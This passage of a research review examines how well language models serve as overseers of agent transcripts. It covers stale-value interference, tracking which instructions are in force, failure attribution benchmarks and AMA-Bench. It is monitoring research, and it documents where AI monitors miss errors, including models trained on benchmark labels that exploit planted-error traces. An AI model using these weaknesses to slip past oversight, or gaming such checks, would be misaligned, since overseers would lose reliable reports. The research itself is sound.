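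Instructions hardly helped. Telling the model to forget all earlier values of a key raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around the instruction. When models first had to say where the answer would be, they correctly said it would be at the end, but they were no more accurate. The one prompt that worked well was a fake exchange in the middle of the stream, in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant gave made-up answers, and the user started a new task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had done at 30 to 45 without it. But this works by getting the model to disregard everything before the exchange, which an overseer must not do.

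Wang and Sun tested four models both with and without written reasoning, which improved only one of them. This is weak evidence about current systems because the tests ended in May 2025 and the reasoning models often ran out of output space at around 100 updates.

### The first value against the last

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) asked models for both the first and the last value of a key in the same streams. If models simply lost track of long streams, they should have as much trouble with the first value as with the last. In the miniature, the first values are heron, zinc and plum, and failing to give them would be retroactive interference.

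With three values per key, the 39 models averaged 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on last values. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's results as the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale and a maximum score of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, by an average of 69.5 points. This average gap was 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps, an effect size (Cohen's d) that researchers usually call large if it is above 0.8.

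Of 9,753 wrong answers about last values, 56.1% gave an earlier value of the right key, 42.5% gave no value, and only 0.2% gave a value that had never appeared in the stream. More than 97% of wrong answers to either question showed no sign of doubt, so a reader can't tell from the tone that a value is out of date.

The wrong values that models returned came mainly from early in the sequence only when each key had three values, which leaves just two wrong values to choose from. With more values per key, the average position of the wrong values moved towards the middle, where random picks would also average out. The evidence that models return *old* values is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they return the *oldest* ones.

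People usually show the opposite pattern. In comparable experiments, learning a new association harms memory of the old one more than the old one harms memory of the new, although long practice with the old material can reverse this. People's recall of the latest value also levels off as old values pile up, while the models' accuracy kept falling. Psychologists attribute this leveling off to people discarding an old association before they store its replacement. A standard transformer instead keeps the attention keys and values it computed for every token, so earlier updates stay intact and compete with the latest one. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, added a step that suppresses outdated entries to a toy model with 793,000 parameters. The model then retrieved the latest value 97% of the time at an interference depth of 10, while all the alternatives stayed below 18%.

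Some of the figures for individual models look doubtful. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 tied for the best score on first values but got 22.0 on last values. A model would get that score if it got everything right with three values per key and nothing right with ten or more. Such a sudden drop seems implausible for a model that recalled first values perfectly even with 300 values per key, so problems with its output may partly explain the score. Chattaraj and Raj also found that larger models do better on first values but not on last ones, which conflicts with Wang and Sun. But they had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and they list GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

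Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on last ones. A large gap is evidently not inevitable in a language model.

### Why favouring recent text isn't enough

Many language models use information near the end of the input better than information in the middle, but they still have trouble picking out the most recent of many values for the same key. The earlier values match the question equally well and may be close to the latest one. In a stream of 18,400 pairs with 46 keys, a key's last two values are on average 46 pairs apart, or 0.25% of the stream, so a mild preference for later text barely separates them.

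Numbers make it worse. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analysed a simplified one-layer transformer that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose the current value's match score is Δ higher than that of each of k old values. If the model picks one of these values, then

P(current value) = 1 / (1 + k·e^(−Δ))

If we fix Δ so that the model is right 95% of the time with two old values, the formula gives these results as the number of old values grows.

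| Old values | Chance of picking the current one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 16 | 70% |
| 64 | 37% |
| 256 | 13% |

The current value always has the highest single score, but the old values together outweigh it. The formula gives an S-curve with a nearly straight middle when plotted against the logarithm of k, much like the decline that Wang and Sun measured. A real model has many layers and can learn to raise Δ as updates accumulate, so this is only a plausible explanation.

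When Guo and colleagues repeatedly reassigned one variable amid unrelated lines, 331 of the 333 wrong answers from the open model Qwen2.5-7B were old values of that variable. When the model made the same kind of error in a related set of dialogues, a simple classifier reading its internal state still gave the current value an average probability of 85%, so the model had the right value but didn't select it. Shifting attention from the old values to the current one corrected 395 of 467 such errors in Llama 3.1 8B, another open model. This is good evidence that attention is at least part of the cause.

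In some tests, models that answered with an old value favored recent ones. With eight old values to choose from, Qwen gave the most recent one in 44% of its stale answers, compared with 12.5% expected from random picks. Wang and Sun likewise found that errors under light interference came from just before the final value. In the 39-model study, however, errors came from early values, and nobody has established which difference between the tests explains the disagreement.

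The same preference can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues took dialogues that repeated an old value and clearly labelled it as no longer current. They moved this reminder closer to the question, from 20–32 messages before it to 2–8, and left the real updates where they were. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of stale answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o, a stronger model, gave no stale answers in either version.

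### Whether current reasoning models still fail

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 46-key test on the reasoning models of late 2026. The closest substitute is a test by Guo and colleagues with 256 old values, in which the model had to report the current value of one record.

| Model | Current value given, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, best of three settings | 4 |
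| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 36 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 36 |

Reasoning models had largely solved the problem for a single value with explicit updates. It is unclear whether they could report 46 values at once, because the number of keys strongly affected Llama 4 Maverick's performance. Reasoning models also did well when they had to act on changed requirements. In 24 procurement and scheduling scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 made the best possible decision in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In the remaining cases, answers were unusable or missing rather than based on old requirements.

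A model that has to answer immediately can still fail after only a few updates. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses an answer in a single pass. Jev correctly answered every question about an individual event in a log, but its accuracy on a user's current state began to fall with only two updates and dropped to 53 to 80% with sixteen. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the same user. Jev could find each update when asked about it, so failing to find the updates can't explain these errors.

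Reasoning models do fail when the current value depends on a long chain of changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots. Each operation rotates the contents of two to four slots, and it counts only if the log marks it as committed and in production. To work out what slot 1 holds, a model can find the last valid operation on slot 1, see which slot the item came from, find the last valid operation on that slot before then, and so on back to the start. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 questions right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, and on nine others it reached its output limit without answering. Both got all 40 right when given the final contents of the slots instead of the history.

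This tests long, error-free calculation as much as recency. All of Opus's 13 wrong answers named an item that had once been in the slot, but after so many moves nearly every item will have been in every slot. The models also had no tools, though a short program could have replayed the log. The result supports having an overseer compute a complicated state with code, but it doesn't show that current models prefer old values.

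### Which version the tests covered

The last value mentioned in a transcript isn't always the current one. In the twelve-step run, the latest test result is a pass, but a later edit made it stale. To judge the agent's claim, an overseer has to match each result to the version of the code it came from and check whether that version is current.

An old value can also reappear late in a transcript. If a setting changes from A to B and A then appears again, the agent may have changed the setting back, or it may only have opened an old file. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) points out that no fixed rule can distinguish these cases using only the values and their order. In a test on 130 software changes, the accuracy of a memory system that treated the latest mention as current fell from 98.5% to 10.8% once every old statement appeared a second time. A company that develops such systems ran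 the test with a small model and deliberately hostile input, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what happens in practice. An overseer with the full transcript has more information, because tool calls usually show whether the agent read the file or wrote to it.

Agents themselves have trouble with outdated evidence. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paused coding agents partway through a task and continued each run twice, once normally and once after a relevant change. In one family of ten scenarios, the agent's evidence described an earlier state of the project, and the agent had to get fresh evidence before editing the code or accepting the work as complete. None of the 17 systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in both versions of the same run. A run failed if it missed any of several checks, so this result may partly reflect strict scoring. The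 benchmark tests agents doing tasks, not models reading transcripts, but it suggests that overseers will see this mistake even in the work of strong agents.

### Which instruction was in force

Instructions are harder to track than settings because a later one doesn't always replace an earlier one. For example, a one-time exception suspends a rule, which then comes back into force. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) classifies each instruction as active, superseded, revoked, expired, waiting for a condition, or overruled by a higher authority.

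| Entry | Rule in force afterwards |
|---|---|
| The user tells the agent to ask before deleting anything. | Ask first |
| The user allows it to delete table A without asking, just this once. | Ask first, except for table A |
| The agent deletes table A. | Ask first |
| The user suggests dropping the rule for test data. | Ask first |
| The user decides against it. | Ask first |

If the agent now deletes a test table without asking, it has broken the rule. An overseer would wrongly clear the agent if it applied the latest permission it could find or mistook the suggestion for a decision.

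*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for the second mistake on 414 tasks. In one example, a user buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then decides against it, so the price should still be for four. When the task details were spread over several messages, average accuracy was 8.1 points lower with a rejected change than without one, and 5.6 points lower with an accepted change. But two neutral clarifications in the same place lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so more than half of each loss may come from the extra conversation.

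An overseer usually receives the whole record at once, so the closer comparison is the version where Chen and colleagues put everything in a single message. In that version, a rejected change lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 6.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, even though the messages were much shorter than a transcript.

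## Finding the step where an agent run went wrong

Failure attribution means finding the step where a failed agent run went wrong and the agent responsible for it, so that maintainers know what to fix. It uses most of the abilities that simpler tests measure separately. A reader has to find the suspicious steps, decide which were mistakes, and work out which mistake came first.

### The decisive error

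Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. The steps before t stay the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If the run now succeeds, step t is a decisive error. A run can contain several, and the answer is the earliest:

t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failed run into a success }

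*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example in which a team of agents had to count the films shared by two top-ten lists.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | WebSurfer, the agent that browses the web, retrieves a table of film rankings. |
| 16 | Assistant, another agent, compares the lists. It leaves out *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth on one list, and counts the film just below it instead. |
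| 19 | The team answers that the lists share five films. The right number is six. |

The error becomes visible at step 19. Correcting the answer there would save the run, so step 19 is a decisive error. Correcting the comparison at step 16 would also save the run, and step 16 came earlier. The table at step 12 was right and needs no correction. The run therefore went wrong at step 16, which a reader can confirm only by checking the comparison against the table at step 12.

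*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "final failure symptom" for the wrong result at the end of a run, to distinguish it from its cause. Models often need to be reminded of this difference. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a debugging method for long runs, prompts the judging model to choose the step that introduced a mistake over later steps that repeat or amplify it.

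Researchers define the step where a run went wrong differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 7. Under the definition above, the answer is step 5. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, which is step 7, because the checker could still have saved the run there. A model that understood this run perfectly would still score zero on it if it used one definition and the labels used the other.

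### Three ways to read a failed run

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for the task, Who&When. It has 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, on questions that mostly require web research. A program assembled 126 of the systems, one per question, and their transcripts have at most ten steps. The other 58 transcripts come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels.

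The researchers gave the transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

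The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both kinds of transcript and over prompts with and without the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| All at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The benchmark's best-known results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, therefore come from two different methods. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored rules that ignore the content of the transcript. Always naming the first step is right for 16% of the short transcripts, and always naming the last is right for 12% of the long ones. These two rules average 14%, so GPT-4o's best method for identifying the step did only about as well as they did.

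Each method fails in its own way. A model that reads everything at once can see which agent caused trouble, but it also has to produce the number of a single step. Reading step by step removes that problem, because the software keeps count. However, the model has to judge each step before seeing its consequences, and one false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flags each sound step with probability f, it reaches step t with probability

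P(reaches step t) = (1 − f)^(t−1)

If a model checks steps in order, stops at the first one it flags, and has a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, it reaches step 5 in 81% of runs but step 50 in only 8%. Binary search needs fewer decisions, about seven for a hundred steps, but if each decision is right 90% of the time, all seven are right in 48% of runs.

The measured effect of length fits this arithmetic. On the Magentic-One transcripts, all three methods became less accurate as transcripts got longer, and the step-by-step method declined most steeply. Step accuracy fell faster than agent accuracy and was close to zero for transcripts of 93 to 130 steps. Some decline is inevitable because longer transcripts have more steps to choose from, and a random guess among 100 steps is right 1% of the time. The researchers split only 58 transcripts into five length groups, so one or two cases could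 noticeably change a group's score.

GPT-4o did better when it combined the two methods, first reading the whole transcript to name the agent at fault and then checking only that agent's steps one by one. It found 12.3% of the faulty steps in the long transcripts this way, compared with 7.9% when it only read step by step. The combination used about 149,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for reading everything at once. The reasoning models of the time also missed most of the faulty steps in the long transcripts, with OpenAI's o1 finding at most 13.8% and DeepSeek R1 finding 6.9%.

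### Scores in late 2026

Newer models are much better at finding the step where an agent run went wrong. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in October 2026 for *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The short transcripts average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29.

| Model | Short: right agent | Short: right step | Long: right agent | Long: right step |
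|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 63 for the short transcripts and out of 28 for the long ones. The test sets almost certainly had those sizes, together about half of the benchmark, so the best scores are quite uncertain.

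| Result | Cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, step, short | 33 of 63 | 40–64% |
| Opus 4.8, step, long | 11 of 28 | 24–58% |
| Opus 5, step, long | 10 of 28 | 21–54% |
| Opus 5, agent, long | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |

Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long transcripts by a single case, so the data can't show which is better.

A larger test in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) gave lower figures. It used Opus 5 on 125 short transcripts and all 58 long ones. When the model read each transcript all at once, it found the step where the run went wrong in 46.4% of the short transcripts and 22.4% of the long ones. Reading step by step, it found 42.4% and 25.9%. It named the right agent in 50 to 59% of the long transcripts, well below the 82% in the smaller test. Different prompts may explain some of this gap, but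 82% is probably too high an estimate for the whole benchmark.

Together, the two studies suggest that a strong model finds the labelled step in about half of short transcripts and in 20% to 40% of long ones. On the long transcripts, random guessing would find it 4% of the time, and always naming the last step would find it 12% of the time.

### Disputed labels and missing inputs

A wrong answer on Who&When isn't always the model's fault. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the long transcripts and found the label uncertain in 14. The reasons overlap:

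- In nine cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.
- In five, two agents shared the blame. In one, the coordinating agent told WebSurfer to click on a control that didn't exist, and WebSurfer clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. The samples are small, but the benchmark evidently understates what GPT-5 could do. Even a model that read all 29 transcripts perfectly would score only 76% if it matched half of the uncertain labels.

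Ma and colleagues test a diagnosis by acting on it. Their method, DoVer, splits a run into separate attempts, identifies a possible mistake in each, rewrites the plan or instruction at that point, and runs the agents again from there. This applies the definition of a decisive error directly, but it often can't show whether the diagnosis was right. On one set of 99 attempts, rerunning confirmed 16 diagnoses, partly confirmed 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but WebSurfer could only scroll one screen at a time.

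Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs against the database and checked when the customer's request became impossible to fulfil. An action made it impossible in only 66 runs (11%). In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human, and the label marks the point where it gave up. On three of their test sets, a rule that always names the last step is right 67 to 96% of the time.

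They also tested Mistral-Small-24B, which read the transcripts. On two of the sets, it found 41% and 5% of the labelled steps. After they specified that the point of giving up counts as the decisive step, it found 85% and 31%. The transcripts hadn't changed, so a large part of its earlier error came from the lack of a definition for the label.

Transcripts can also leave out evidence. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it had read, which Chen and colleagues judged makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. Their April 2026 benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with each agent's full input at every step, along with the system's prompts, tools and design. A model that read each run all at once found the step where it went wrong in 28% of cases with this material and in 16% with the agents' outputs alone. Its accuracy at identifying the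 responsible agent fell less, from 62% to 51%.

People also agree less about which step went wrong than about which agent was at fault. When the experts labelled TraceElephant independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Errors that researchers plant

One way to get more reliable labels is to plant the error deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the 12,326 failed runs in Who&When Pro were made by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. Deng and colleagues tested three large models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on 300 of these runs and on the original benchmark. When the models read each run all at once, they found 68 to 72% of the planted errors but only 15 to 18% of those in the original benchmark.

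The higher scores could mean that models are good at attribution when the labels are clean, or that planted errors are easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found strong evidence that planted errors leave traces. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-counting classifier picked the step with the planted error in 95 to 100% of runs, even though it saw only one step's reasoning at a time and so couldn't compare steps. In one of these systems, planting the error removed all written reasoning from the later steps, so the last step with reasoning was the one with the planted error in 310 of 311 runs.

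Models without special training didn't depend on that second trace. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points. Models trained on the benchmark's labels, which had scored 99.7 to 100%, lost 31 to 99 points. A near-perfect score from a trained model may therefore be very weak evidence that it can diagnose a real failure.

### What a probe can read inside a small model

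Zheng and colleagues asked whether models that name the wrong step nevertheless hold information about the right one. They studied seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model read a transcript once, and the researchers recorded its internal vector at the last token of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each vector x a score:

s(x) = w · x̂ + b

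Here x̂ is the standardised vector, and training sets w and b so that labelled steps score higher than the rest. For a new transcript, the probe outputs the step with the highest score.

The second method, grafting, changes the model's own answer. The researchers looked for two groups of attention heads. Heads in the first group put most of their weight on the labelled step when the model was about to answer, and heads in the second strongly influenced which step number it wrote. In a new transcript, up to five heads from the first group vote for a step, and the method adds a signal for that step's number to the output of the second group. It uses labels to choose the heads, but not for the transcript being tested.

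These are the percentages of steps that four of the models got right, with the best of three prompting methods for comparison.

| Model | Short: prompt | Short: probe | Short: graft | Long: prompt | Long: probe | Long: graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
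| Gemma 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

The probes and grafting each beat the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of transcript. The labelled step is clearly easier to read from these models' internal activity than from their answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the answer but don't express it.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the prompted model had none, so the probe could have learned what kinds of steps annotators tend to blame. Because of the causal mask, the vector at a given step contains nothing about later steps, so the probe can only detect steps that look like probable mistakes when they happen, not check whether a mistake went on to ruin the run.

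Choosing among many probes could also inflate the scores if the test results influenced the choice of layer. With two probes per layer, Qwen 7B has 56. If 56 independent probes each had a true accuracy of 15%, the best would typically get about 30% on 28 transcripts by luck. Real probes overlap a lot, so the effect would be smaller.

Xu and Gao's results are another reason for caution. They trained a probe on the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, using a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. The probe found 78% of the planted errors but 31% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, with no training on the task, found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones.

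Grafting is somewhat better evidence that the model itself has useful information, because the vote comes from the model's own attention. But the researchers' software converts the passage the heads attend to into a step number, and some of the gain may come from that conversion. In that case, the model could locate the passage but not work out its step number. None of these results shows that a frontier model has similar hidden knowledge. GPT-5.6 Terra's ordinary answers on the short transcripts were already better than any of the small models' probes.

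### Graphs and sequence models

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, first has a model link each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. In the film example, the links go from step 12 to 16 to 19. The model then marks suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. Finally, it judges which correction would have made the run succeed. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the step where the run went wrong in 52.7% of Who&When cases, compared with 17.9% when the model read the whole transcript at once and 43.5% for the best rival method.

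Bakish and colleagues added structure in stages, which shows how much each stage contributes. These are Opus 5's results on the 125 short transcripts.

| What the model received | Right step |
|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 46.4% |
| Same text, with consecutive steps by one agent grouped together | 48.8% |
| Groups with summaries, and links showing which results later steps reused | 52.0% |
| A graph that a model built for each run, which Opus 5 could explore while checking the original steps | 55.2% |

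The total improvement is 11 transcripts out of 125. The full method found the faulty step in 29.3% of the 58 long transcripts, four more than reading the raw text did. Graphs seem to help, but they help a strong model much less than DeFA's large gain over reading the whole transcript at once would suggest.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) hardly uses a language model. It turns each step into a vector and trains a small network to score the sequence. It found 29.6% of the faulty steps in the short transcripts and 23.0% in the long ones, better than GPT-4o with any of the three reading methods, and took 0.61 seconds per short transcript. Its score on long transcripts is similar to those of Zheng and colleagues' probes. StepFinder has a built-in preference for early steps, and removing it lowered the score by about three points on each set. The preference helps only if new failures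 also tend to start early.

*AgenTracer* (2025) describes a language model trained to find the step that caused a failure. Its training data included more than 2,000 runs, some with planted errors and others with failures that a correction had repaired. According to Bakish and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version found 37.3% of the faulty steps in the short transcripts and 20.7% in the long ones. It did much better than GPT-4o in 2025, but Opus 5 now does better without special training.

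### How much of the difficulty is about order

A model can name the wrong step because it didn't recognise the mistake, attributed the failure to a different one, or recognised the right event but misplaced it in the sequence. Only the last is a failure to track order. No study separates the three directly, but some comparisons narrow down the possible causes.

The gap between agent and step accuracy might suggest a problem with tracking order. Zheng and colleagues' scoring counts the agent as correct if the agent at fault acted at the step the model named, so every correct step also counts as a correct agent. On the long transcripts, Opus 5 got the agent right in 23 and the step right in 10, so 13 of the 18 wrong steps it named were by the right agent. When it had the right agent, it also had the right step 76% of the time in short transcripts but only 43% in long ones.

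Part of this gap between finding the agent and finding the step comes from the task itself. On the long transcripts, random guessing is right about the agent 12% of the time and about the step 4% of the time. WebSurfer also makes more of the decisive errors than any other Magentic-One agent, so a model that tends to blame it will often name the right agent. An agent in a long run may also try much the same thing many times, and a model that tracked the order of events perfectly would still have to decide which attempt caused the failure.

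With the grouped transcripts, Opus 5 picked the labelled step in 48.8% of cases, came within one step in 60.0% and came within three in 80.0%. Its wrong answers were therefore one step off 22% of the time and within three steps 61% of the time. Because the transcripts are short, random errors would be about as close. In a nine-step transcript, a wrong step picked at random is next to the right one 22% of the time and within three steps 58% of the time. This suggests that when Opus 5 was wrong, it had usually blamed a different event.

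In Deng and colleagues' results, by contrast, 35 to 37% of the wrong answers were exactly one step off when their three models read everything at once, about twice the 17% or so expected from random errors. The share was 18 to 25% with binary search and step-by-step reading, where the software keeps track of position. The most likely explanation for the excess is that the models often found the right event but gave the number of the step next to it.

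Changes in format also indicate that keeping track of positions was probably a large part of the problem for some models. Grouping consecutive steps by agent leaves the evidence unchanged, yet it raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the short transcripts from 20.6% to 48.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.8% to 45.2%. Before the change, 76% of Sonnet 4's wrong answers had named the right agent. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points from the grouping, or three transcripts. GPT-4o's accuracy on the long transcripts rose from 6% to 24% when Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a reminder of the annotators' instructions, but they made both changes at once, so the gain can't be credited to numbering alone.

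The results also show no consistent effect of an error's position in the run. In TraceElephant, models found 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of Magentic-One's runs, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake may show no effect until much later, while late mistakes leave obvious evidence nearby. The other two systems in TraceElephant showed no such trend. In Who&When's short transcripts, Sonnet 4 did worse on later errors, finding 10.8% of those at step 5 or beyond.

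Most of a strong current model's wrong answers seem to come from misjudging which event caused the failure, often when evidence is missing or experts dispute the label. Tracking the order of events is probably the smaller part of the difficulty. A direct test would show the model the labelled step and the step it wrongly chose, then ask separately which came first and which caused the failure. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

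## Answering questions about whole agent runs and system logs

Even experts disagree about which step made a run fail. Questions about what happened, such as what the agent did at a certain step or what state it left behind, have more definite answers, so they are a fairer test of how well a model reads a transcript.

### How a transcript differs from a book or a chat

Most tests of long inputs use novels, encyclopedia passages or conversations. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *AMA-Bench* from agent runs because their transcripts are quite different. Much of a transcript is machine output, such as tables, code, web page markup and error messages. A reader can safely skip the greetings and repetition in a chat, but a single number or file name in a transcript may be the answer to a question.

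Software made for chats can fail completely on such text. Mem0, a memory system, condenses what it reads into short facts. The researchers gave it a few sentences in which a man introduces himself, and it extracted four facts, including his job and his dog's name. It extracted none from 15 turns of an agent moving around a simulated house.

Transcripts also contain many steps that look the same but mean different things. In one run of a text-based game, the agent had to move a lampshade from a rack to a table. It entered the same command to put the lampshade there 18 times in 80 steps, and the run failed. At step 0 the command failed because there was no lampshade in sight, and at step 60 it failed because the agent hadn't picked the lampshade up. To explain either failure, a reader has to know where the agent was and what it was carrying then, which depends on its earlier actions.

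### The runs and questions in AMA-Bench

AMA-Bench has 208 real runs in six domains. They average about 57,500 tokens, but this average is misleading.

| Domain | Runs | Average steps | Average tokens | Longest run, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 51 | 22 | 6,049 | 10,718 |
| Software engineering | 36 | 103 | 19,296 | 28,615 |
| Web tasks | 31 | 25 | 34,265 | 166,260 |
| Open-ended questions, answered with tools | 30 | 41 | 288,651 | 996,826 |
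| Games | 30 | 150 | 14,909 | 33,360 |
| Simulated household tasks | 30 | 130 | 26,306 | 60,717 |

The 30 runs on open-ended questions contain 72% of all the tokens. The other 178 runs average about 18,500 tokens each, which is short for a current model.

Annotators with research experience in agents wrote 12 questions about each run, or 2,496 in total, and a second annotator checked each run's questions. The questions fall into four categories:

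- recall, which covers temporal and sequential information
- causal inference, such as whether an action was possible at a given point
- state updating, which means tracking how something changed
- state abstraction, which means picking out the important content of a long stretch

In a sample of 720 questions, 72% required evidence from more than one place in the run. In those cases the evidence was spread over 16 steps on average.

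### What the scores measure

These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the eight models tested. Each model received the run itself, or as much of it as fit.

| Model | Recall | Causal inference | State updating | State abstraction | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 62.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 36.6 | 51.8 |
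| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.3 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 51.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.4 | 45.1 | 42.9 | 30.9 | 43.6 |

GPT-5.2 beat a smaller model from the same family by eight points on recall but did no better on state updating, the category where stale values would do the most harm. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the best models would probably score above 72% now.

GPT-5.2's recall score of 77% doesn't measure how well it tracks order. One published recall question is about a run in which an agent had to star the eight most-starred projects on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The agent kept typing new search terms without deleting the old ones. The model is told that the search text starts running together in steps 14 to 16, and has to answer "At which step does the title first show 'most starred repositoriesstars'" and identify the action that caused this. The correct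 answer is step 15, because of what the agent typed at step 14.

The question contains the exact words to look for and narrows the search to three steps, so answering it is mostly lookup. The last part, working out which action produced the page, is harder. Entries in this run appear to show the page as it was before each action, so the page at step 15 is the result of step 14. A reader who assumed that each entry shows the result of its own action would wrongly attribute that page to step 15. Models were also often off by exactly one step when they tried to identify the step that made a run fail, and differences in transcript format like this one could contribute to those errors. Zhao and colleagues don't give a separate score for questions about order.

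Some runs were also too long for the models, so the researchers cut out the middle of those runs. GPT-5.2 could have received at most 40% of the longest run, and Qwen3-32B only 3%. The cuts matter because about 63% of the evidence in the sampled questions lay in the middle three-fifths of the run. But they can't explain most of the errors, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had room for every run in full and scored the same as Qwen3-32B.

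The language model Qwen3-32B also graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human annotators on 278 of 300 answers from GPT-5.2. It marked 197 of the 300 correct, while the annotators marked 205 correct, so it underrated GPT-5.2 by about three percentage points in this sample, too little to change the overall findings.

### Longer runs with the middle cut out

To test the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues generated runs in two simulated worlds, a text-based game and a grid of rooms. They used software to generate questions and answers from the simulator's records, with 240 questions at each of five run lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Models that read the run directly did well on the shorter runs, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens.

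This is probably not good evidence that models lose track of long transcripts. The comparison used Qwen3-32B and the 8-billion-parameter version, and the larger model's context window holds 32,768 tokens. The drop starts where the researchers had to begin cutting out the middle of the transcripts, and the evidence needed to answer the questions is concentrated there. If that evidence was distributed in the same way at every length, Qwen3-32B would have received about a quarter of it at 64,000 tokens and a tenth at 128,000.

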